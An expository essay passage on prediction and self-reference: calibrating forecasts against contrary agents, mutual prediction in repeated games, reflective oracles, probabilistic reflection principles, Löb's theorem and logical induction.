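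If Clara goes out, the 40% record gets worse by 0.6 when the coin gives 40%, and the 60% record improves by 0.4 when it gives 60%, so on average his records get worse by 0.1. If she stays in, the 40% record improves by 0.4 or the 60% record gets worse by 0.6, so the average loss is 0.1 whichever she chooses. If he uses 49% and 51% instead, the average loss falls to 0.01. When the two errors differ in size, he can use a biased coin that favours the forecast with the smaller error.

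He can nearly always find such a pair. She cannot go out less often than a forecast of 0% implies, or more often than a forecast of 100% implies. Between these extremes, he must have either a forecast whose record is exactly right, which he can repeat, or two neighbouring forecasts with errors in opposite directions. He can make his long-run error as small as he likes by using forecasts that are close enough together.

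This works only if Clara doesn't see the result of the coin toss before she decides. She can know the whole method, all the past forecasts and the exact odds of the toss. But if she learns each night's forecast before deciding, she goes out after every 49% and stays in after every 51%, and both records are as bad as before. So the forecaster still needs some secrecy, but has much less to hide than without randomising.

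If the forecasts do become known, a weaker kind of calibration is still possible. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) judge a forecaster by the combined record of nearby forecasts. They prove that a deterministic method can guarantee calibration in this sense, even if everyone knows each forecast in advance. For instance, Clara's brother could say 49% and 51% on alternate evenings, and she would go out after every 49% and stay in after every 51%. His forecasts would average 50%, which matches how often she goes out.

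Whether the weaker guarantee is good enough depends on how people use the forecasts. The forecasts will not mislead someone who treats 49% and 51% almost alike, but someone who places a large bet whenever the forecast is above 50% will lose every time.

### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days for which the second says 50%, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

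The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, separates the two. Counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, the first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25, where lower is better. Statisticians split the score into two parts:

B = K + R.

K measures miscalibration. R measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The second forecaster has K = 0 and R = 0.25, so its entire score comes from failing to distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

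Foster and Vohra's result guarantees only that K becomes small. If Clara tosses a fair coin every evening to decide whether to go out, her brother can be calibrated by always saying 50%, but he won't know whether to cook dinner for her. A forecaster who can't foresee the toss can expect a score of 0.25 at best. Scriven had noted that a contrary agent can always resort to choosing at random, which gives the predictor only one chance in n of being right if there are n equally likely options.

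### Published forecasts that come true

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast published by a pollster or economist can be exactly right even if people react to it. The forecaster has to allow for the reaction in advance and publish a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted.

Suppose that a pollster publishes the share p of the vote that a candidate will get, and that the candidate then gets 0.7 − 0.3p. The higher the forecast, the more supporters drift away. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 52%. If the pollster publishes 52% instead, the candidate gets 54.4%. The accurate forecast satisfies

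p = 0.7 − 0.3p,

which gives p = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.538. If the pollster publishes 53.8%, the candidate gets 53.8%.

A fixed point exists whenever the actual share changes with the forecast without jumps. The actual share must be at or above a forecast of 0% and at or below a forecast of 100%. Since it never jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range.

Scriven seems to have overlooked this when he argued that a contrary agent can falsify statements of probability as easily as definite predictions. In his example, if the predictor says the agent will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, the agent does so (100 − r)% of the time. But a prediction of 50% comes true. The agent can falsify every percentage only if its response jumps, as Clara's does.

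Rummens and Cuypers are also too pessimistic in saying that an equation of the form P = f(P), where f(P) is the agent's response to the prediction P, will generally have no solution. Even a box with only two lights can respond in four ways: it can always flash red, always flash green, do what the prediction says, or do the opposite. Only doing the opposite rules out a correct prediction.

Scriven had a better objection to Simon's result. He argued that voters may well react abruptly at 50%, because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose that a candidate has 56% support, but that supporters with 10% of the vote desert whenever a poll predicts victory. The candidate then gets 46% if the published forecast is above 50% and 56% otherwise, so no forecast is right. If only 4% would desert, a forecast of 52% would come true, because the candidate's vote would stay above 50%.

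The pollster also has to know how voters will react. Scriven pointed out that the pollster has information the voters lack, and that a single rich voter could repeat the poll, work out the forecast and spoil it. But in an electorate of a million, one vote changes the result by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so that voter can spoil an exact forecast but not one to the nearest 1%.

A large group can be easier to forecast than one of its members. Suppose that each of a thousand people goes to a small beach only if the forecast turnout is below a personal limit. If everyone's limit is 50%, they all behave like Clara, and either all of them go or none do. But if their limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% is correct, because the half with higher limits go and the rest stay away. Each person still switches abruptly between going and staying away, but they switch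 at different forecasts, so the total turnout changes almost smoothly as the forecast changes.

### When the contrary agent is imprecise

Clara can defeat a probability forecast only if she can learn or compute it, she has enough computing power and time to do so before she acts, and her behaviour changes abruptly when the forecast crosses 50%. Two agents who try to predict each other can run into the same difficulty.

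Even if Clara reads every forecast in time, a small error in her reading removes the jump. Suppose her brother shows his forecast with a needle on a dial, and she misreads it by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. When the needle is at 48%, she has a 70% chance of reading a figure below 50%, so she goes out on 70% of such evenings. When it is at 50%, she goes out on half of them. Her brother can now be calibrated by leaving the needle at 50%, without tossing a coin or hiding anything, though he still won't know on which evenings she will go out.

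## Agents that predict each other

Clara's brother had no choice to make when he only had to forecast what she would do. If both of them have a choice, each one's best move depends on predicting what the other will do, so both predictions have to be correct at once.

### Matching pennies

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use a simple game to show that perfect prediction can fail even without any limit on information or computing power. Suppose Clara and her brother each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. She pays him a dollar if the pennies match, and he pays her a dollar if they differ. In the paper's version, both players are programs that never randomise, and each has the other's full source code.

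If he plays heads and she predicts it, she plays tails. But if he predicts that, he plays tails too, and then she should have played heads. Each of the four outcomes has a loser, who would have chosen differently if they had predicted correctly. At least one player must therefore predict wrongly or never finish predicting. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither finishes, because his program runs hers, which runs his, and so on. The economist Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while playing the game itself.

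Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose at random. If Clara plays heads with probability c, her brother can expect to win

c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

dollars by playing heads, and 1 − 2c by playing tails. When c is 0.6, heads is worth 20 cents to him and tails costs him 20 cents, so he should always play heads. The two are equal only when c is ½. If both toss fair coins, each can correctly predict the other's probabilities, and neither can gain by changing. Such a combination of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium.

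This equilibrium is stable only in a weak sense. While Clara tosses a fair coin, her brother can expect to win just as much by playing heads every time as by tossing one too. But if he always played heads and she noticed, she could win every round.

### A grain of truth

Players usually have to learn about each other from past moves. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player's strategy gives the probability of every move after every possible history. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, updates them after every round, and always does what is best given those beliefs. The players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each initially gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under this condition the players learn to predict each other,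 and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

The bound for averages of forecasting methods applies here too. If a player gives the true strategy a probability of one in a million, the player's total penalty will be at most 20 points higher than that of a forecaster who knew the strategy from the start. Even a tiny initial probability is therefore enough to stop the forecasts from staying badly wrong.

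The hard part is finding a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. The best response to such beliefs has the same form, so the set contains a grain of truth. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

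Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because an agent that learns and responds optimally usually needs to be more powerful than what it is learning about, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

### Strategies the opponent has ruled out

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) shows how learning can fail in matching pennies. Suppose Clara plays against her brother, who wins when the coins match. Each thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some probability. One optimal plan for her brother is to keep repeating Clara's first move, and one for Clara is to keep playing the opposite of his first move. Neither plan is one of the three strategies they consider possible.

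If both start with heads, he plays heads from then on and she plays tails. Once he has seen her play both sides, he is certain that she is tossing a coin. He loses every round after the first and can only attribute this to bad luck, even though a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing tails ten times in a row.

Considering more strategies doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar calls the strategies that players treat as ordinary "conventional". They might be all the strategies that a program below a certain length can carry out. He requires the set to be neutral, which means, among other things, that:

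- it treats both players and both sides of the coin alike, and does not depend on the payoffs;
- if it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped;
- for every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one that makes only moves the first might make.

He proves that in matching pennies, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every conventional strategy and also have a conventional best response. The same is true of many other games in which neither player has a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does, though in some of these games the result holds only if the players are impatient.

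The proof is another diagonal argument. For any deterministic conventional strategy s for Clara's brother, let s′ be the strategy for Clara that always does the opposite of s. Since s′ is a trivial variation of s, it is also conventional, and s loses every round against it. If her brother could learn to predict s′, he would do better by abandoning s, so s would not be a best response to his beliefs. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because if a random strategy is optimal, so is every deterministic strategy it might follow.

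In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. He allows for exceptions, such as when both players start out certain that the other is tossing a fair coin, and both do toss one. But then they were in equilibrium before the game started, and learning was supposed to explain how they got there. Nachbar argues that players have to be somewhat naive about each other, because a strict rule that they allow for any strategy they would find optimal themselves leads to a paradox, even though it may seem rational.

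In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal strategies, not every conventional one. With this weaker requirement, learning can succeed in a class of games that includes coordination games, in which both players want to make the same choice. But players can still fail to coordinate if they consider only Nachbar's three strategies. Suppose both win when their pennies match, and in the first round one plays heads and the other tails. Each can then switch to the other's side and stay there, so that they never match.

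### Uncertainty about the other's tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that the players are slightly unsure of each other's tastes, but make no assumptions about which strategies the players consider possible. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on the coins, such as an ice cream cone if both show heads or a milk shake if both show tails. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each treat. Both are perfectly rational, and they learn about each other only from past moves.

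If neither player randomises, at least one forecast must be badly wrong. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If matching on heads is worth $1.01 to Clara's brother and the other payoffs are still a dollar, he is indifferent only if he thinks Clara will play heads with probability 2/4.01, or about 0.49875.

His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so he can have at most that many forecasts. But his taste for the treat could be any number in a continuous range, so there is zero probability that one of these forecasts is exactly the one he needs to be willing to randomise. This is true in every round, so neither player ever randomises, and at least one of them is always forecasting badly.

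This simple argument, which Foster and Young credit to James Jordan, covers players who care only about the present round. Their theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, in two-player zero-sum games where every equilibrium gives each move positive probability. If the uncertainty about tastes is small enough, for almost all tastes it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict. That player's average squared error does not fall to zero, and play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium.

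The theorem depends on perfect rationality. If Clara tosses a fair coin, her brother earns only a quarter of a cent less per round by also tossing a fair coin than by always playing heads. If he accepts that loss and she accepts a similar one, both can toss fair coins and correctly forecast 50%. The impossibility result therefore need not apply to reasoners who ignore very small differences, though this does not explain how the two would come to play this way.

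### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for even perfectly rational agents to randomise. They use an oracle, which in the theory of computing is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program may be able to answer. A question to their "reflective oracle" consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that always finish with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

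- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

A contrary program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. When x is 0.3, this probability is 70%, so the oracle should always have answered yes. When x is 0.8, it is 20%, so the oracle should always have answered no. But when x is ½, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and there is no contradiction because the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

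Another program can ask about the contrary program using different values of p. It will get yes for 0.49 and no for 0.51, and can make the range arbitrarily narrow, but no finite number of questions will show that the probability is exactly ½. A program therefore cannot detect that it has reached the threshold and behave differently there.

Agents can use the same oracle to choose between two options. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected values of the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

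(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. It takes option 1 if the answer is yes and option 0 if the answer is no. The agent never runs the program it asks about, so two agents can reason about each other without going into an endless loop.

In matching pennies, heads is option 1, a win counts as 1 and a loss counts as 0. For Clara's brother, the formula reduces to c, the probability that Clara plays heads, so he asks the oracle whether c is above ½. She asks whether he plays tails more than half the time. If c were above ½, he would always play heads, so she would always play tails and c would be 0. If c were below ½, he would always play tails, so she would always play heads and c would be 1. The oracle must therefore give both of them random answers with even odds, and both play heads half the time.

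Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle must answer every question about every program without contradicting itself, and Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that this is possible. A published forecast has a fixed point if people's response changes continuously with the forecast, but the oracle's correct answer jumps from yes to no when a program's probability crosses p.

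For the contrary program, the required probability of a yes is 1 when x is below ½ and 0 when x is above ½. At ½, the third rule allows any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph of required against actual probability, this adds a vertical line that joins the two levels and passes through the fixed point, where both probabilities are ½. Without random answers, only the ends of that line would be allowed, and there would be no fixed point.

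A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani covers cases like this, in which a response can be a range of values. Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of it to all questions at once. They assign a probability to each answer the oracle can give and to each program's output being 1, and work out which new assignments are consistent with the present one. The new answers must follow the three rules, and each program's new probability must agree with its next step. For example, if that step is to toss a fair coin, the new probability is the average of the probabilities for the two ways the program could continue.

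The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent assignment exists, and this assignment defines a reflective oracle. The proof does not show how to calculate it.

### Solving the grain-of-truth problem

Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. This set contains all the strategies of ordinary programs, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set, because an agent can find one by consulting the same oracle. The players therefore no longer have to be more powerful than each other.

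They also cover agents that do not know the rules of the game. Such an agent may never try an action it wrongly believes to be dangerous, and so never discover its mistake. The agents therefore use Thompson sampling, in which each agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts on it for a while. Over time, the probability that these agents play within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1.

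In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They gave one for players who always act on their current beliefs in a known, repeated game. In matching pennies, such players eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability if they care little about the future.

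This does not contradict Nachbar, because the set of strategies does not meet his condition that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that works through a list of all programs. In round t, it uses the oracle to predict the tth program and makes the move that program is less likely to make. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy in at least one round and cannot be its counterpart.

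Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it needs payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the set of strategies is too small to allow this. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves worth exactly the same, a coincidence to which Foster and Young gave a probability of zero.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related method to obtain a grain of truth. Its oracle answers questions about the forecasts of a particular predictor, which averages over programs that can consult the oracle. The predictor can therefore forecast a world that contains other agents using the same predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues had earlier suggested giving Solomonoff's idealised forecaster access to a reflective oracle, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies this combination.

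### What reasoners with limited time can do

No program can replace a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question. A second program could use this method to estimate the probability for a question about its own output, then do the opposite of the likelier answer. The second program is deterministic, so it would output 1 either always or never, and the oracle's answer would have to be certain. The estimate would then be accurate enough to identify that answer, and the second program would make it false, which is a contradiction.

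Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is still "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its estimates so that they converge to the oracle's probabilities. But nobody can know in general how long to wait for a given accuracy. An estimate of 50% may be nearly right, or it may change to 90% after another million steps.

Exact answers are possible if the agents make only a limited range of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite set of queries into an ordinary game, provided that the programs make only queries from that set and consult the oracle a limited number of times. Any method that finds a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds the oracle's answers. Restricting the class of programs avoids the limit on prediction, just as it avoids the limit in Rice's theorem.

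Agents who do not share an oracle may still make inconsistent predictions. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and can avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle may predict that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. If each person relies on a different oracle, they collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, but speculate that this assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

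People have limited time, so they must stop reasoning about each other's reasoning after finitely many steps. They can also use simple rules. In one such rule, called fictitious play, a player assumes that the opponent chooses moves at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from past moves, and makes the best response. According to Nachbar, when both players use this rule in matching pennies, each comes to believe that the other plays heads half the time, which matches the long-run frequencies. But typically neither player is randomising, so someone who knew both rules could predict nearly every move. In some games with more moves or more players, play follows cycles that are obvious to an onlooker but that the players never detect.

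## Trusting one's own reasoning in degrees

A reflective oracle stays consistent because it may answer at random when a probability falls exactly on the threshold. In 2013, two years before the paper on oracles, Christiano had used a similar idea for a single reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs. He worked it out with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at a MIRI workshop, and they wrote it up as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, the result that Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold. The four hoped that a reasoner with degrees of belief could trust itself in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for a reasoner who relies on proofs.

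### A margin of error

Let P(φ) be the probability a reasoner gives to the sentence φ, and suppose these probabilities obey the usual laws. If the reasoner were certain of every true comparison between one of its own probabilities and a number, as we might want, then it could not consistently give any probability to the sentence G, "P(G) is below ½", as with Christiano's sentence X.

Christiano and his co-authors asked for slightly less. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

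if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner that gives rain a probability of 70% is then certain that the probability it gives is between 69.999% and 70.001%, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 70%. Christiano considered this a small sacrifice, since programmers also avoid relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

Any value of P(G) above or below ½ still leads to a contradiction, because the reasoner would be certain which side of ½ it was on. But if P(G) is exactly ½, the reasoner is certain only that P(G) lies within every interval around ½, however narrow. It can then give a 50% chance to P(G) being very slightly below ½, which is what G states. This agrees with P(G) = ½, so there is no contradiction.

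The principle needs a margin on both sides. If it also covered statements of the form a ≤ P(φ) < b, we could set a to ½. The reasoner would then be certain that P(G) is at least ½, so P(G) would have to be 0.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic has no formula for truth. Logicians usually respond to Tarski by discussing truth in a separate, richer language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. The 2013 paper objects that the second approach sets no limit on how many sentences lack a truth value and provides no formula for identifying them. Under the reflection principle, every sentence has a probability, and the language can express statements about that probability.

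Philosophers usually apply probability only to statements that don't themselves mention probability. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) drops this restriction and examines which basic logical laws the resulting self-referential probabilities should obey.

### Why such a reasoner can exist

The reflection principle has to hold for every sentence at once. The 2013 paper proves that this is possible using Kakutani's theorem, which also supports reflective oracles. For any P that obeys the laws of probability, let F(P) be the set of probability assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b. P satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to F(P).

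Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a P if F meets three conditions. The first is that F(P) is never empty. This holds because we can interpret the symbol P as the actual probabilities and assign probability 1 to every statement that is then true. The second is that F(P) contains every mixture of its members. This holds because if two assignments give a statement probability 1, any mixture of them does too.

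The last condition is that if P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and Q₁ in F(P₁), Q₂ in F(P₂) and so on approach Q, then Q must belong to F(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.4, then from some point onwards so do P₁(φ), P₂(φ) and the rest. The corresponding Qs assign probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies in that range, and therefore so does Q. The argument would fail with "at least 0.3" in place of "above 0.3", because P₁(φ), P₂(φ) and the rest could approach 0.3 from below.

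The proof doesn't provide a way to calculate P. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said they had shown that something like this should exist, but not how to compute it.

### A reasoner certain of a falsehood

The loss of exact self-knowledge also makes the reasoner certain of a false sentence. Let K be the sentence "P(K) is below 1". If P(K) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and P(K) would be 1. So P(K) must be 1, which makes K false.

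The reasoner is also certain that P(K) is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and every later number in this endless sequence, while still being below 1. No ordinary number fits that description, but the axioms of arithmetic also allow "nonstandard" number systems, which contain infinitely large numbers and therefore fractions infinitely close to 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* credits Fallenstein with the general result that any reasoner who satisfies the principle gives zero probability to the standard account, in which only the ordinary numbers exist.

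The same post describes a way round this, which is to drop the usual assumption that someone who is certain of each item in an infinite list is certain of the whole list. A version of the reflection principle is then compatible with believing only in ordinary numbers.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, to analyse sentences like "this sentence is probably true". The corresponding sentence about proof in a formal system S is "S proves this sentence". S can prove that if S proves the sentence, then the sentence is true, so by Löb's theorem S proves the sentence.

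Now let H be "P(H) is above ½". The reasoner is certain that if P(H) is above ½, then H is true, because that is what H states. If Löb's theorem carried over directly, the reasoner would have to believe H. But the reflection principle allows it to give H a probability of 0. It is then certain that P(H) is below ½, and so that H is false, which is consistent. (Kakutani's theorem still works if we consider only assignments that give H a probability of 0, because F leads from each of them to others of the same kind.)

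Löb's proof fails at its third line. Its auxiliary sentence ψ becomes "if P(ψ) is above ½, then H". Since the reasoner is certain that H is false, ψ amounts to "P(ψ) is at most ½". This is another contrary sentence, so P(ψ) has to be exactly ½. The third line becomes "if P(ψ) is above ½, then P(H) is above ½". The reasoner knows that P(H) isn't above ½, but it can't tell on which side of ½ P(ψ) lies, so it gives the third line a probability of only 50%.

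So a reasoner of this kind can be certain that "if I am confident of H, then H is true" without already believing H. A formal system that meets Löb's conditions can't do this for any sentence. The example doesn't show that the reasoner can adopt such a belief about every sentence, or that doing so would be wise.

### Leaving the work to a successor

In his announcement, Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. When we try to construct such an example, a new problem appears.

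Suppose a seal in the dam needs replacing at some point, with no deadline. A new controller takes over each day, and they all share the same reflective P. Each one replaces the seal if P gives less than a 99% chance that a later controller will do so, and otherwise leaves it. Let Rₙ be the statement "some controller after day n replaces the seal".

Suppose P(R₅) is below 99%. If the seal is replaced after day 6, it is replaced after day 5, so P(R₆) is at most P(R₅) and therefore also below 99%. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain of this, and therefore certain that the controller on day 6 will replace the seal. But then P(R₅) should be 100%, which contradicts the assumption that it is below 99%. The same argument works for every day, so P(Rₙ) is always at least 99% and nobody ever replaces the seal.

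Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. If each controller instead demanded a proof of Rₙ in a system that proves only truths, they could not all put off the job, because Rₙ would have to be true. To illustrate what Löb's theorem prevents, Fallenstein described an infinite line of mathematicians, each of whom accepts a theorem because a supervisor accepted it, though nobody in the line proves it. Löb's theorem stops the dam's program from trusting its successors, but it also protects the program from this mistake. A deadline would help the probabilistic controllers, because the last one could not leave the work to a successor.

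A commenter on the announcement found a different problem, in how an agent makes choices. Let J be the sentence "P(J) is below 10%", so that P(J) is 10%. Option A pays 10 points if J is false and nothing if J is true, while option B pays 5. Option A should therefore be worth about 9 points. But an agent that is certain it will choose B may also believe that J would be true if it chose A. It then prefers B and chooses it, as it was certain it would. Fallenstein had met similar cases and concluded that the reflection principle was too weak here, because it need not hold under the supposition that the agent takes an action it is certain not to take.

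These cases support Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's 2025 point that an agent which escapes the Löbian obstacle will not necessarily approve successors like itself.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides a method that a computer can carry out, which the 2013 result did not. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of a set of axioms.

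Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that chooses a strategy for each day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Here, any pattern of truth and falsehood that doesn't contradict the theorems proved so far counts as possible. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

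If the price of the twin prime conjecture swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 cents and selling at 60. The price in a logical inductor therefore has to settle down.

The criterion also makes prices adjust before a proof is found. A quick program might print a new theorem every day, although each proof takes centuries. If the day's theorem kept selling for 80 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 20 cents on each when the proof arrived. So the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Where no quick method finds a pattern, prices reflect frequencies. For example, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

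To find the prices, the algorithm combines the traders into one large trader with a controlled budget. It looks for prices that stay the same when it raises the price of everything this trader buys and lowers the price of everything it sells, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. At these prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. Only finitely many sentences are on sale each day, and a computer can find nearly correct prices by brute-force search. On day n, the large trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ from the remaining error, so its total gain never exceeds $1.

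### Trust in the axioms

A logical inductor based on ordinary arithmetic comes to trust arithmetic in a limited way. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n increases. But the price of "arithmetic is consistent", which puts no limit on the length of the proofs, approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1. This fits Gödel's second theorem, since arithmetic neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

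Garrabrant and colleagues note that a much cruder reasoner could do as well on the first of these tests by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But it would trust an inconsistent theory for as long as the contradiction stayed hidden. A logical inductor does better when a quick program can list inconsistent theories. By day n, it gives the nth theory on the list almost no chance of being consistent, even if the shortest contradiction is extremely long.

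The inductor treats programs similarly. If a quick program lists computations that never stop, the probability it gives to "the nth one stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0, even if no proof shows that they run forever. The inductor does not become certain that any individual computation of this kind will never stop.

### Prices that refer to themselves

Let Gₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of Gₙ is below 80 cents". A share of Gₙ pays $1 if the price is 79.99 cents and nothing if the price is 80 cents. A trader who could react perfectly to the price would always profit by buying in the first case and selling in the second.

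The rules exclude this trader because the number of shares a trader orders has to change continuously with the price. Someone who buys below 80 cents and sells above it must order nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Gₙ approaches 80 cents, so closely that no quick method can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%. The traders are like Clara when she could not read the needle exactly and her brother could be calibrated without hiding his forecast.

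### Trusting later beliefs

An agent that postpones a decision, or leaves it to a later version of itself, needs to trust beliefs it doesn't hold yet. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor does not expect its probabilities to drift in a particular direction. Over time, the probability it assigns to a sentence φ on a given day approaches the probability it expects to assign on a chosen later day.

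This is compatible with a complete lack of trust. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a dam is safe, and expects that after studying it she will be certain of the opposite of the truth. If the dam is safe, she will put the chance that it is safe at 0%, and if it isn't, at 100%. Her expected future probability is therefore 50%, the same as her present one, but she would be foolish to rely on her future judgment.

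In a shorter account of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, begin with the statement □φ → φ, which expresses trust in a proof system. They replace proof with high confidence:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

This means that if the reasoner learned that it would later give φ more than 95%, it would give φ at least about 95% now. An exception is when φ is the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 95%". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above 95%, it knows that φ is false and should give φ probability 0.

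The theorem that they prove blurs the condition. Let m = f(n) be the later day, and let wₙ be a weight that depends on the later price Pₘ(φₙ). The weight is 0 when that price is too low and 1 when it is high enough, and it rises steadily between the two over an interval of width δₙ at the threshold pₙ. Let Tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ stand for the value that the reasoner expects on day n. Then

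Eₙ(Tₙ × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to nothing as n grows. The theorem holds for all sentences φₙ, thresholds pₙ and widths δₙ that a quick program can list. The later day m must come after n, and the time needed to calculate m must be at most some fixed power of m.

Dividing both sides by Eₙ(wₙ), when it isn't zero, gives nearly the simpler statement above. If the reasoner learns that its later probability for the awkward sentence with a threshold of 50% will be exactly 50%, it gives the sentence almost no chance of being true. But if it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence about a 50% chance.

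This is a real form of self-trust, and a computer can carry it out. But these guarantees all concern the long run, and the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. The theorem doesn't show that the reasoner's trust is justified on day 10, or even on day 10 million. Fallenstein wanted a risk of at most 1 in 100 billion at each change, starting with the first. A logical inductor may make any finite number of bad judgements before its prices improve, and an agent that rewrites itself might not recover from even one.

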